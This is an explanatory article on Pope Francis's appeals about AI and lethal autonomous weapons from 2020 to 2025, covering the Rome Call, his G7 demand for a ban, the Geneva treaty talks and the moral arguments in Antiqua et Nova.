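# Pope Francis on artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons, 2020–2025

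## The weapons debate, papal documents and the Rome Call of 2020

Pope Francis led the Catholic Church from March 2013 until his death in April 2025, and in the last five of those years he often addressed artificial intelligence (AI). In February 2020 he supported the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short declaration of general principles that Microsoft and IBM signed alongside a Vatican academy. In June 2024 he asked the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, to ban weapons that select and kill people without a human decision. His successor, Leo XIV, addressed the subject in an encyclical in May 2026. In November 2026 the states that had discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than ten years met again but did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

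The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, is a subject of international law. It signs treaties, sends ambassadors, and is a party to the arms convention under which the Geneva talks take place. A pope who wants a weapon banned can therefore preach against it and also send a diplomat to the talks where governments would have to negotiate the ban.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

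Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have no agreed definition, as the UN's disarmament office acknowledges in *What are LAWS?* (UNODA). The closest thing is a working description from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the national delegations that discuss the question in Geneva. A draft from the GGE on LAWS (2025) covers any combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the target's parameters beforehand. A system would therefore still count if an officer told it to look for a certain type of armoured vehicle in a certain valley, but it chose which vehicle to attack and when.

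Stop Killer Robots (2025), the international coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty, describes the same idea in terms of time. After a person activates the weapon, there is a period in which it can apply force without further approval, and its processing of sensor data determines what it hits, where and when. On this view, autonomy is a way of using a weapon, not a type of hardware like a landmine or a drone.

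The operator of a remotely piloted drone may sit a continent away, but still identifies the target, controls the weapon and decides to fire. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), compares drone operators in law to the pilots of crewed aircraft. No treaty or customary rule forbids armed drones as such, and the operator and the chain of command are accountable for the strike. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that works on AI risks, draws the same contrast in a guide for diplomats.

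Similar aircraft can count as autonomous weapons or not, depending on who makes the decision. UNODA gives the example of the loitering munition, an exploding drone that waits over an area until either an operator on the ground or its own sensors locate a target. An autonomous weapon does not need AI. Mines, which go off on a simple trigger, have had rudimentary autonomy for decades. AI can also draw a human operator's attention to objects in the field of view without being able to respond to them, so a ban on autonomous weapons would leave a good deal of military AI unaffected.

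### The Geneva talks and the Holy See's part in them before 2020

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers. In 2013 its parties agreed to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up the formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. The group drafts and recommends, but only the parties can decide, at their annual meetings or at the review conferences they normally hold every five years.

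Both bodies work by consensus, so nothing passes while a party objects. As the group's last year of work opened, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that the rule applied even to a non-binding text. On 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years, the group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. These included a characterisation of the weapons, which the ICRC (2026) had urged states in August not to weaken. But at a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

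In November the rule blocked the next step, a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The convention has 128 parties, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, was enough to prevent the mandate.

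The Holy See had spoken on the subject from the beginning. At the November 2013 meeting, its representative in Geneva, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, supported the plan for expert talks. His speech, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (Tomasi, 2013), called autonomous weapons and drones "distinct" but was mostly about drones. He spoke of populations living in constant fear of strikes and asked who bears responsibility when the pilot is thousands of miles away. He asked for "great caution" about greater automation.

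Six months later Tomasi was much firmer. In a speech on 13 May 2014, which Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) printed in full, he asked whether machines programmed well enough to comply with the laws of war could truly replace humans in decisions over life and death. "The answer is no", he said. Even a weapon that obeyed every rule would therefore be unacceptable to the Holy See, because no human would have made the decision. Tomasi cited the blinding-laser protocol as a precedent for acting before a weapon spreads, but did not explicitly ask for a ban.

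By 2018 the Holy See was asking for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). On 22 November that year Tomasi's successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, urged the parties to take "a courageous and enlightened decision of prohibiting LAWS", as CNA's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) reported. Vatican diplomats had thus brought the demand to governments fifteen months before the Rome Call and more than five years before Francis took it to the G7 summit himself.

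### How much authority each kind of text carries

The papal documents on AI are Church teaching, while a diplomat's speech in Geneva states only the policy of the Holy See. The documents vary in authority, which affects how easily a Catholic legislator or soldier can set one aside.

An encyclical carries the most weight of the papal texts relevant here. It is a long letter from the pope to the whole Church, and often to "all people of good will", and popes use it for teaching they mean to last. A papal message, such as the one for the World Day of Peace each 1 January, also appears under the pope's name, but it is shorter and written for a specific occasion. An address is a speech to a particular audience and usually carries less weight than a message.

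A note comes from one or more dicasteries, the departments of the Holy See. Two of them, the dicasteries for doctrine and for culture and education, wrote *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI. Francis approved it and ordered its publication. This ordinary form of approval gives a note papal backing, but the note is still an act of the dicasteries.

None of these forms makes a text infallible, and no papal text binds a government. The Second Vatican Council, in its constitution *Lumen Gentium* (1964), nevertheless asked Catholics for a "religious submission" of mind and will to the pope's ordinary teaching. It said that Catholics can tell what a pope intends from the character of the document, how often he repeats a point and how he puts it. Repetition is the important test for Francis's statements on weapons, since a sentence from a speech gains weight when he repeats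 it elsewhere. Theologians also separate moral principles from judgements about practical means, so a Catholic may accept that no machine should decide to kill and still doubt that a particular treaty is the best way to prevent it.

### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Rome Call is not part of that ranking because it is a joint declaration with outside bodies. It came from the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute that studies scientific and legal questions related to the Church's teaching on human life. Kahn (2020), in the Fortune report *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, noted that the academy had earlier influenced Church positions on stem cell research, gene editing and cloning.

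Five people were the first to sign the Rome Call, in Rome on 28 February 2020: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, president of the academy; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, executive vice president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, director-general of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO); and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister of innovation. Kahn also counted David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, as a signatory. The sponsors' press release, now online as RenAIssance Foundation's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), describes Sassoli only as attending. Francis did not sign, but Paglia read out a speech the pope had prepared.

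In that February speech, Francis described "algor-ethics", which became the Call's signature term, as a bridge by which the principles of Catholic social teaching could enter digital technology. He had used the word in November 2019, at a congress in Rome on protecting children online, when he appealed to computer engineers to take personal responsibility for the ethical development of algorithms. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) explains the idea as "ethics by design", meaning that developers are to build ethical principles into each algorithm from the start of its development.

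The body of the Call has three parts. The first, on ethics, starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and sets three requirements for technical progress: it must include every human being, aim at the good of humankind and of each person, and care for the planet. This part also states that AI must never be used to exploit people, which is the closest the document comes to a flat prohibition. The part on education calls for new curricula across the humanities, science and technology, access to lifelong learning and offline services for the elderly, and the use of AI to help people with disabilities learn and work.

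The Rome Call's section on rights comes closest to law. It describes legal regulation as indispensable "in some cases" and singles out facial recognition as a technology with a higher risk to human rights. It also says it would be essential "to consider some form of 'duty of explanation'", without adopting the duty outright. Such a duty would let people affected by an algorithm learn the logic behind its decisions, and would require the system's criteria, purpose and objectives to be understandable.

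The document ends with six principles. The sponsors later reworded them more plainly for the public in the RenAIssance Foundation's *The call*, and the two versions differ.

| Principle | Text of February 2020 | Later short version |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must "in principle" be explainable | AI systems must be understandable to all |
| Inclusion | The needs of all human beings must count, so that everyone can benefit and develop | Systems must not discriminate, because every human being has equal dignity |
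| Responsibility | Those who design and deploy AI must proceed with responsibility and transparency | "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does" |
| Impartiality | Do not create bias or act on it | AI systems must not follow or create biases |
| Reliability | AI systems must work reliably | AI must be reliable |
| Security and privacy | AI systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | Unchanged in substance |

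The interesting change is to the principle of responsibility, which originally called for good conduct from developers and users but in the later version requires that someone answer for what each machine does. Applied to a weapon, that would be a serious demand, close to one Tomasi made in Geneva in 2014 when he warned of an "accountability vacuum". The Call's sponsors did not draw this connection in either version.

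The 2020 Rome Call does not contain the words "weapon", "war" or "military". It comes closest to the subject when it describes AI systems as "tools to build and maintain international peace", a phrase it pairs with a demand for "robust digital security measures". A company could accept every line and continue building an autonomous weapon without violating any explicit prohibition, though it would have to reconcile the work with the general language about dignity. The Holy See had already asked governments to prohibit these weapons, so the omission cannot mean that the Vatican had no position.

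### Signatories and critics

The Rome Call's new signatories since 2020 have been religious bodies, companies and civil-society groups. Jewish and Muslim representatives joined at a Vatican event in January 2023 (L'Osservatore Romano, *The life and future of a human being must not be left*, 2023), and the network company Cisco followed in April 2024. Sixteen more signatories joined at a conference in Hiroshima in July 2024. The chipmaker Qualcomm signed in June 2025 and the software company Salesforce that October. The newest civil-society names on the list kept by the RenAIssance Foundation, which Francis established in 2021 to promote the Call, date from January 2026.

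In a release on the Hiroshima event, the Holy See Press Office (2024) described the Rome Call's platform as "representative of most people on the planet", reasoning that 85 per cent of the world's population identifies with a religious tradition and that leaders of all the major religions had signed. This inference is weak because a religious leader's signature shows little about what followers think of AI or whether they have heard of the document.

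Doubts about the Call's force came early. RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020) expected sceptics to repeat Stalin's alleged question about how many divisions the pope has. Kahn predicted that critics would call the document vague, impractical and unenforceable. The text does not specify to whom an algorithm must be explainable, and some of the most effective systems are very hard for anyone to interpret. Researchers also disagree about how to measure reliability. Kahn added that campaigners had faulted earlier AI principles for avoiding explicit prohibitions, such as a ban on autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense issued ethical guidelines for AI in the same month as the Call, so a commitment to ethical principles was clearly compatible with military use.

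The sponsors have answered that the Call is only a beginning. Paglia said at the ceremony that the first signing was "not a culmination, but a starting point", and that companies which joined made a commitment with real costs. Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, Paglia's successor at the academy, said in the RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) that the task was to translate ethics into practice and that stating abstract principles was not enough. The foundation's *Join Us* requires member organisations to make concrete commitments, promote the principles and report on what they have done. It includes no outside audit or penalty, however, so the sponsors' reply answers the charge that the Call is vague better than the charge that nobody enforces it.

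The difficulty was clearest with military contracts. Kahn wrote that Microsoft had recently won JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, and would run military workloads that included AI applications for war fighting. He added that some of that work, such as the use of drones for targeted killings, "might not sit easily" with the Vatican's principles. (The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and later divided its successor among four companies, including Microsoft.) Kelly gave a general assurance about IBM in his Rome speech: "We don't simply hand over our technology to anyone who will pay for it." Kahn reported no answer from Microsoft about the contract, and wrote that neither company had said whether it would police what customers run on its cloud.

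## What Francis asked governments to do, 2020 to 2025

Seven months after the Rome Call, Francis himself raised autonomous weapons with governments in a video address to the UN General Assembly, delivered in Spanish on 25 September 2020. In the Holy See's English version, *To the Seventy-Fifth Session of the United Nations General Assembly* (2020), he mentioned lethal autonomous weapons systems once, as his example of new military technology that made the erosion of multilateralism more serious. He said such weapons "irreversibly alter the nature of warfare, detaching it further from human agency".

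Francis did not ask the Assembly to act on autonomous weapons, though he made many other requests in the speech, including debt relief for poor countries and vaccines for those who could not pay. A few sentences after his remark on autonomous weapons, he urged support for the treaties on nuclear disarmament, non-proliferation and prohibition. He mentioned AI in a different part of the speech, in connection with the human freedom to limit technology, and did not link it to weapons. Archbishop Jurkovič, one of his diplomats, had already asked for a prohibition on autonomous weapons in Geneva almost two years earlier. The speech is therefore little evidence of Holy See policy, but it shows how far the pope's personal statements to governments on the subject went in 2020.

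### The World Day of Peace message for 2024

Three years later Francis devoted a document to AI. *Message of the Holy Father for the 57th World Day of Peace* (Francis, 2023) addressed heads of state and government, religious leaders, civil society and the general public. Its theme was "Artificial Intelligence and Peace". Francis signed it on 8 December 2023, and the Vatican published it on 14 December, ahead of the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024.

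The message has eight parts. In the first two, Francis praised science as a product of human creativity but warned against presuming that the designers of algorithms will act ethically. He wanted public bodies to examine the ethical questions and protect the people affected. The third part covers machine learning and the plausible falsehoods that text generators produce. The fourth covers the limits of calculation and the "technocratic paradigm", his name for a way of thinking that judges every problem by efficiency and technical power. The fifth deals with automated decisions on mortgages, jobs and asylum claims, as well as surveillance and the loss of work. The last three cover weapons, education and international law.

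Part 6, on weapons, opens with remote-controlled systems. Francis argued that distance had dulled people's sense of the devastation these weapons cause and of their own responsibility for it. Archbishop Tomasi had made a similar argument about drones in 2013. Francis called research on lethal autonomous weapons a cause for "grave ethical concern". He concluded that because a machine cannot be morally responsible, it was imperative to ensure "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems". He also worried that sophisticated weapons could reach terrorists.

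Francis demanded oversight here and did not call for a ban anywhere in the message. He came closest when he wrote that the most advanced technology should not serve to make the violent resolution of conflicts easier. Taken literally, that would exclude most military AI, but he attached no legal measure to it. Oversight by itself is a fairly loose requirement, because an operator who watches a weapon choose its targets and can call off an attack is overseeing it in some sense. The three adjectives make the requirement stricter, and "meaningful" is the campaigners' own word, but Francis did not explain how much supervision would be enough.

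In part 8 he urged nations to agree on "a binding international treaty" to govern how every kind of AI is built and used. He wanted the treaty to encourage good practices as well as prevent harmful ones, and he wanted the poor and powerless to have a voice in the debate over regulation. He did not mention weapons in this part.

The two requests are easy to confuse because they appear two parts apart in the same message about AI and peace, and because campaigners also want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. A reader who remembers only that the pope asked for a treaty in a document on war will probably assume he meant a weapons treaty.

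A government could grant either request and refuse the other. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that works on human rights, opened a binding convention on AI for signature. It is roughly the kind of treaty Francis described in part 8, but it excludes national defence and so does nothing about weapons. A state can also require human supervision of its weapons without any treaty. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the United States has still opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty in Geneva.

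### The address to the G7

Francis asked for a ban six months later, on 14 June 2024, at the G7 summit in Borgo Egnazia, a resort in southern Italy. Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni had invited him to the session on AI. According to *Italy's G7 2024 Presidency, AI Safety and the Debate on Its Future* (Davies, 2024), the invitation built on the Rome Call, and Meloni expected his presence to contribute to an ethical framework for AI. The summits began in 1975, and Francis was the first pope to attend one, according to the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group.

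Francis's statement opened the leaders' discussion. Italy had also invited the leaders of ten countries outside the G7, including India, Brazil and Türkiye. He met the presidents of Ukraine and France and the prime minister of Canada before the session, and the leaders of India, Türkiye, Kenya, Brazil and the United States afterwards. Several of the leaders there governed states that could block a mandate in the Geneva talks.

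Francis told the G7 leaders in Italian that he had a long and a short version of his address and would read only the short one. The Holy See Press Office's *Partecipazione del Santo Padre Francesco al G7 a Borgo Egnazia* (2024) contains both. The main cut was an entire chapter on how AI works, including his example of software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home, and his claim that generative AI only rearranges and reinforces what it finds. He also dropped a warning that neither users nor programmers would fully control the more advanced systems. He added a few remarks, in one of which he recommended *Lord of the World*, an English novel from the early 1900s about a future without politics. Where the prepared text called for political action, he told the leaders that "your action" was urgent.

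Francis read the passage on weapons in full at the G7. He introduced it with "allow me to insist", according to the Holy See Press Office's English translation, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). Given the tragedy of armed conflict, he said, it was urgent "to reconsider the development and use" of lethal autonomous weapons "and ultimately ban their use". The first step would be "an effective and concrete commitment to introduce ever greater and proper human control". He ended with a general rule: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

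In December Francis had asked governments to supervise their weapons. Six months later he asked them to prohibit the use of one class of weapon, with human control as the first step. This was a large change in what he personally said in so short a time, but Vatican diplomats had long demanded a prohibition.

### What "ultimately" and "use" leave open

Francis, who wrote and spoke in Italian, said that governments should rethink these weapons *per bandirne l'uso*, "in order to ban their use". The French and German translations also make the ban the purpose of the rethinking. The English version adds the word "ultimately", which could let a reluctant government treat the ban as a distant goal and settle for more human control for now.

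However, Francis gave no date for the ban in the Italian original. There, too, he asked governments to begin with a commitment to greater human control. He did say *cominciando già*, "beginning already", which urges them to start on that commitment immediately.

Two other phrases lost some of their meaning in English. Where the English has "proper" human control, the Italian has *significativo*, or "meaningful", so Francis was closer to the campaigners' vocabulary than the English suggests. The Italian also says that no machine should ever choose *whether* to take a human life, which rules out a machine deciding to spare someone as well as deciding to kill them.

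If governments keep adding human control until a person decides on every attack, their weapons will no longer be autonomous by the Geneva group's description, and the first step will have achieved the same result as the ban. The risk for Francis's position is that a government stops partway, declares its existing level of control sufficient and never reaches the ban.

Francis asked governments to reconsider both the development and the use of these weapons, but to ban only their use. On a strict reading, a state could still design, build, store and perhaps sell them. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids development, production and stockpiling as well as use. The protocol on blinding lasers, which Tomasi had held up as a precedent, forbids use and transfer but not possession. A ban limited to use would therefore not be unusual, but it would leave armies with weapons they could deploy at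 short notice. It seems unlikely that Francis meant to approve of stockpiles, since in the same sentence he asked governments to reconsider developing the weapons.

Francis also did not define the weapons he wanted banned, referring only to "devices like the so-called 'lethal autonomous weapons'". A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles selects and attacks targets, but it does not normally choose to kill anyone. His closing rule would not obviously cover such a gun, so governments would have to decide whether the ban should.

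### The G7's response

The G7 leaders thanked Francis in their communiqué for his presence and contribution. They did not take up the ban in their paragraph on military AI, but recognised "the need for a framework for responsible development and use". This wording assumes that development and use will go ahead, although Francis had asked the leaders to reconsider both.

For that framework, the leaders pointed to two existing texts and encouraged more states to endorse them. One was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The other was the call to action from REAIM, an international conference on responsible military AI that first met in The Hague the same year. Neither is legally binding, and neither prohibits autonomous weapons. The leaders said that endorsements would help ensure that military AI complied with international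 law, especially international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought.

The G7 leaders used firmer language about the courts in the same part of the communiqué, writing that AI systems "must not interfere with the decision-making power of judges". This is close to Francis's concern about software in the courts, which he had left out of the speech he read aloud. The G7 therefore accepted that a human being must make judicial decisions, but it made no similar statement about soldiers' decisions.

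The summit communiqué is weak evidence of the speech's effect, because officials had negotiated it over the preceding months and Francis was unlikely to change it by speaking on the second afternoon. It is better evidence of the seven governments' existing position. They preferred voluntary standards that let them keep developing military AI, while Francis was asking them to give up part of it.

### The message to Hiroshima

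Francis repeated the demand less than a month later to a conference in Hiroshima called AI Ethics for Peace, which more than 150 people from thirteen countries attended on 9 and 10 July 2024. The Pontifical Academy for Life organised it with Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and a commission of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel. Representatives of eleven religions took part, along with members of the Japanese government and representatives of Microsoft, IBM and Cisco.

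On the second day, religious leaders signed the Rome Call in the Peace Memorial Park. The Holy See Press Office mentioned Christians, Jews, Muslims, Buddhists, Hindus, Zoroastrians and Bahá'ís among them. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) adds Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism. Andrea Ciucci, a priest who helped coordinate the meeting, said in Word&Way's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican Joined Religious Leaders to Change the Narrative* (2024) that it was difficult to bring Muslim and Jewish representatives together. He thought religions would make no progress by debating theology but could cooperate on something of practical benefit to humanity.

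Archbishop Paglia read out the pope's message. In *Message of the Holy Father for the “AI Ethics for Peace” Meeting*, Francis (2024) quoted at length from his G7 address, repeating both his distinction between the choices a machine makes and the decisions a person makes, and his whole demand on weapons, including the word "ultimately". He added a request to the participants, writing that it was crucial that "united as brothers and sisters, we remind the world" of that demand. At the summit he had asked governments for a ban in his own name, and he now wanted other religions to ask for it with him.

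Catholic news services understood it that way. McLellan (2024), in *Pope asks world’s religions to push for ethical AI development*, wrote that Francis had asked the participants to push jointly for a ban, and the National Catholic Register's *Pope Francis Tells AI Leaders* also summarised the message as a call for one. Both summaries left out "ultimately", which made them closer to the Italian than the official English translation was.

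It is less clear that the participants adopted the pope's demand for a ban. The Rome Call, which they signed, does not mention weapons. At the conference, the Franciscan AI ethicist Paolo Benanti presented a new addendum to it on generative AI. The organisers also issued a Hiroshima Appeal, which, according to their own summary, called for AI to be used only for the good of humanity and the planet, and for an immediate end to all armed conflicts. An end to all wars is a much bigger request than a ban on one weapon, but it is easier to sign because no government or company has to give up a particular programme.

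### The requests compared

Between 2020 and 2024, Francis moved from describing a danger to asking for supervision and then for a prohibition, but the legal form of his requests did not develop at the same pace. In these texts he asked for a binding treaty only once, in December 2023, and it was for AI in general. When he asked for a ban on autonomous weapons, he did not name a treaty, the Geneva talks or a deadline. The leaders at Borgo Egnazia could reasonably infer a treaty, since a ban between states would in practice need one, but he left the drafting to others. Vatican diplomats had more specific proposals, including a moratorium.

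In his Hiroshima message, Francis made the demand for the second time in four weeks, using the same words and adding nothing new. The repetition gave the demand some weight within the Church.

| Text | Addressed to | What Francis asked for | How binding it would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN address, September 2020 | UN member states | Nothing specific on autonomous weapons | Not applicable |
| World Day of Peace message, part 6, December 2023 | Political and religious leaders and the public | Human oversight of weapon systems | Unspecified; national rules could be enough |
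| World Day of Peace message, part 8, December 2023 | The "global community of nations" | A treaty on AI in general | Binding on states that join, but it might not cover weapons |
| G7 address, June 2024 | Leaders of the G7 and guest countries | More human control, then a ban on use | A ban implies binding law, but he named no treaty or date |
| Hiroshima message, July 2024 | Religious leaders and other participants | Help in reminding the world of the G7 demand | A moral appeal, with no legal duty on those present |

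## The reasons given against letting machines choose to kill

Francis put his demand to governments in a few sentences. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a 117-paragraph note on artificial and human intelligence, explains the reasons for it most fully. Francis approved the note on 14 January 2025, and the two dicasteries that wrote it published it on 28 January. It is meant mainly for people who pass on the faith, such as parents, teachers and bishops.

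Only six of the note's paragraphs (98 to 103) deal with war. In paragraph 100, the dicasteries repeat Francis's G7 demand on autonomous weapons but omit the word "ultimately", saying he had called for "a prohibition on their use". The note gives four supporting reasons in different places: machines are not moral agents, people are not data, autonomous weapons make war easier, and they could lead to catastrophe.

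### Choosing and deciding

The argument from moral agency starts from a distinction Francis drew at the G7 between choosing and deciding. In the Holy See Press Office's text, a machine "makes a technical choice among several possibilities", using either fixed criteria or statistical inference. People can also decide, which Francis described as more strategic and as requiring "a practical evaluation". He linked deciding to *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom. A navigation app can choose the fastest route, but the driver decides whether the journey is worth making.

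Applied to weapons, the argument in the Vatican's note runs roughly as follows:

1. Only a person is a moral agent, because only a person acts freely, follows a conscience and accepts the consequences (paragraph 39).
2. Killing someone requires moral judgement, which only a moral agent can exercise (implied in paragraph 100).
3. A lethal autonomous weapon identifies and strikes its target without direct human intervention (paragraph 100).
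4. When it kills, therefore, nobody has made the judgement that the killing required. No machine should make that choice (paragraph 100).

Most of the difficulty is in the second step. People don't expect weapons such as bullets to have a conscience, so the argument works only if selecting the victim is part of the moral act of killing rather than a technical detail of carrying it out.

An obvious reply is that the human commander who sent the weapon did decide. *Warfare* (2026) applies this reply to criminal law. A machine has no *mens rea*, the guilty mind that serious crimes usually require, but it may make more sense to blame the person who chose to use it. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) makes the related point that people design, deploy and control all the "machine minds" in use. The commentator in The Daily Signal's *Pope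 Leo, AI, and Just War Theory* considers it an evasion to say "the system selected the target".

The Vatican agrees with much of this, and in paragraph 46 it holds people who use AI and follow its results ultimately responsible for "the power they have delegated". Its more practical complaint, in paragraph 44, is that it can be hard to find out who is to blame for a bad result when a system has learned its own way of solving a problem. A law could settle that by making the commander responsible for everything the weapon does.

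Legal responsibility would still not supply the missing judgement. A commander who releases a weapon over a valley has accepted that people there may die, but has not considered whether any particular one of them should. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay about knowledge and authority rather than weapons, suggests why this might matter to the victim. We presume that even an inscrutable judge has reasons, and we can petition him for them, but an authority without humanity can only dictate. A soldier who raises a white flag is also making a petition. This argument seems better than the one about blame because it holds even if someone is legally responsible for every death.

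### Whether machines would obey the law better than soldiers

The objection that a machine might behave better than a soldier is harder to answer. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave six reasons to expect this. He argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It could have better sensors, combine information faster and feel no fear or anger. It could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could also monitor the soldiers beside it and report their crimes.

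Arkin's evidence is mostly about human failure. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

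These figures show that soldiers set a low standard, but not that any machine meets it. Arkin himself wrote that it was too early to tell whether his project would succeed, and he listed telling combatants from civilians among the unsolved problems. In a later debate, he called the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and argued that technology must reduce it. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), some defenders go further and argue that restricting autonomous weapons is itself ethically problematic if they would kill fewer innocent people.

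In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) replied that recognising a lawful target takes more than good sensors. A man with a rifle may not be a fighter, and an unconscious soldier, whom the law protects, can look much like one lying in ambush. Sparrow thought such judgements would need human-level intelligence. That reply weakens as AI improves, and AI has improved a great deal since 2016. Even then, Sparrow conceded that machines might outperform people against submarines, aircraft or tanks in a confined area with few civilians.

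Sparrow also questioned the comparison with soldiers. He argued that someone who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse it by pointing out that others typically kill three. In his view, the standard for protecting civilians is arguably perfection, and a machine that beats the average satisfies only those who judge weapons by the number of dead. This seems too quick, because an army that goes to war will probably kill some civilians whichever weapon it picks, and civilians have a strong interest in fewer of them being killed.

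In a 2024 statement to the UN Disarmament Commission, which the dicasteries quote in a footnote, the Holy See answered that these weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects capable of complying with international humanitarian law". If this is a prediction that machines will break the law, better engineering could refute it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises the law as requiring attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians, keep each attack proportionate and take feasible precautions. A machine's behaviour might one day meet all these requirements.

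It is safer to read the sentence as a point about who can obey. A lift that will not move when overloaded conforms to a safety rule, but it has no obligations to anyone. On this reading, Arkin could be right about casualties and the Vatican's objection would still stand. If he is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and the dicasteries do not discuss in paragraphs 98 to 103 whether those deaths would be acceptable. Armies could prevent some of them by using the same sensors and software to warn a soldier that a target looks civilian, while leaving the decision to the soldier.

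### People as data

The argument from dignity takes its premises from parts of the note that are not about weapons. Paragraph 34 bases a person's worth on being created in the image of God, not on skills or achievements. Paragraph 94, on surveillance and the scoring of citizens, quotes Francis's refusal to let a person's uniqueness "be identified with a set of data". An autonomous weapon aimed at people compares sensor readings with a stored profile and attacks what matches, so on these premises it treats its victims as less than persons.

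The dicasteries do not spell out this step in their section on war, but a footnote there repeats Francis's claim that human dignity depends on proper human control over machines' choices. *‘Target’ or Man?*, a Catholic commentary in New Oxford Review, argues more directly that an enemy soldier remains a person and that armies should not leave a machine to process people as if they were objects.

Sparrow developed a secular version from the work of the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at them as a person. Sparrow argued that when a robot picks the victim, nobody seems to relate to the victim in this way.

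Sparrow then found a weakness in this argument. If the robot is only a tool, the relation may hold between the victim and the officer who launched it, as it does when an officer fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away. So he relied instead on shared conventions. He thought most people feel that killing someone by robot treats them like vermin, and that this feeling makes it disrespectful, just as mutilating a corpse is wrong even though the dead do not suffer. He admitted that this argument was weaker than critics of the weapons might like, but thought it was enough to justify a treaty.

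The Vatican regards dignity as inherent, so basing the dignity argument on convention is awkward. But without convention, the dicasteries would have to explain why the cruise missile is different. The argument also counts against some killing that people approve. In a "signature strike", a person orders a drone attack on people because their behaviour fits a pattern, possibly without knowing their names. Bell (2025), a US Army War College fellow, studied such strikes alongside landmines and unrestricted submarine warfare as precedents for the risks of autonomous weapons. Because signature strikes also reduce victims to data, the dignity argument can single out autonomous weapons only when combined with the argument about moral agency.

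### Easier wars and larger disasters

Paragraph 99 is about the decision to go to war, which Catholic teaching allows only as a last resort in legitimate self-defence. Francis had already pointed to the numbing effect of distance. The dicasteries add that autonomous weapons work against the principle of last resort by making war more viable, and that they could outgrow human oversight and start a destabilising arms race.

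Autonomous weapons could plausibly make war easier to start. A government that sends soldiers has to account for the dead, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats as a political barrier to war. But the dicasteries give no example of a war that began for this reason, and defenders of these weapons count the safety of a country's own soldiers as a benefit, as a columnist acknowledges in The Boston Pilot's *Just war theory in the age of AI weapons*.

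Sparrow accepts that robotic weapons make war more likely, but points out that remotely piloted drones and other ways of fighting at a distance do too. Arkin also worries about what he calls "numbed killing" by remote operators, but draws the opposite conclusion, that engineers should build restraint into the weapon because people feel too little at that distance. The argument in paragraph 99 supports caution about a wide range of weapons and gives little reason to ban autonomous ones in particular.

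Paragraph 101 of *Antiqua et Nova* warns of catastrophe. It considers it "a small step" from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and reports that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" in such technology because it could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity. It says this danger demands serious attention and renews the Second Vatican Council's call to evaluate war "with an entirely new attitude".

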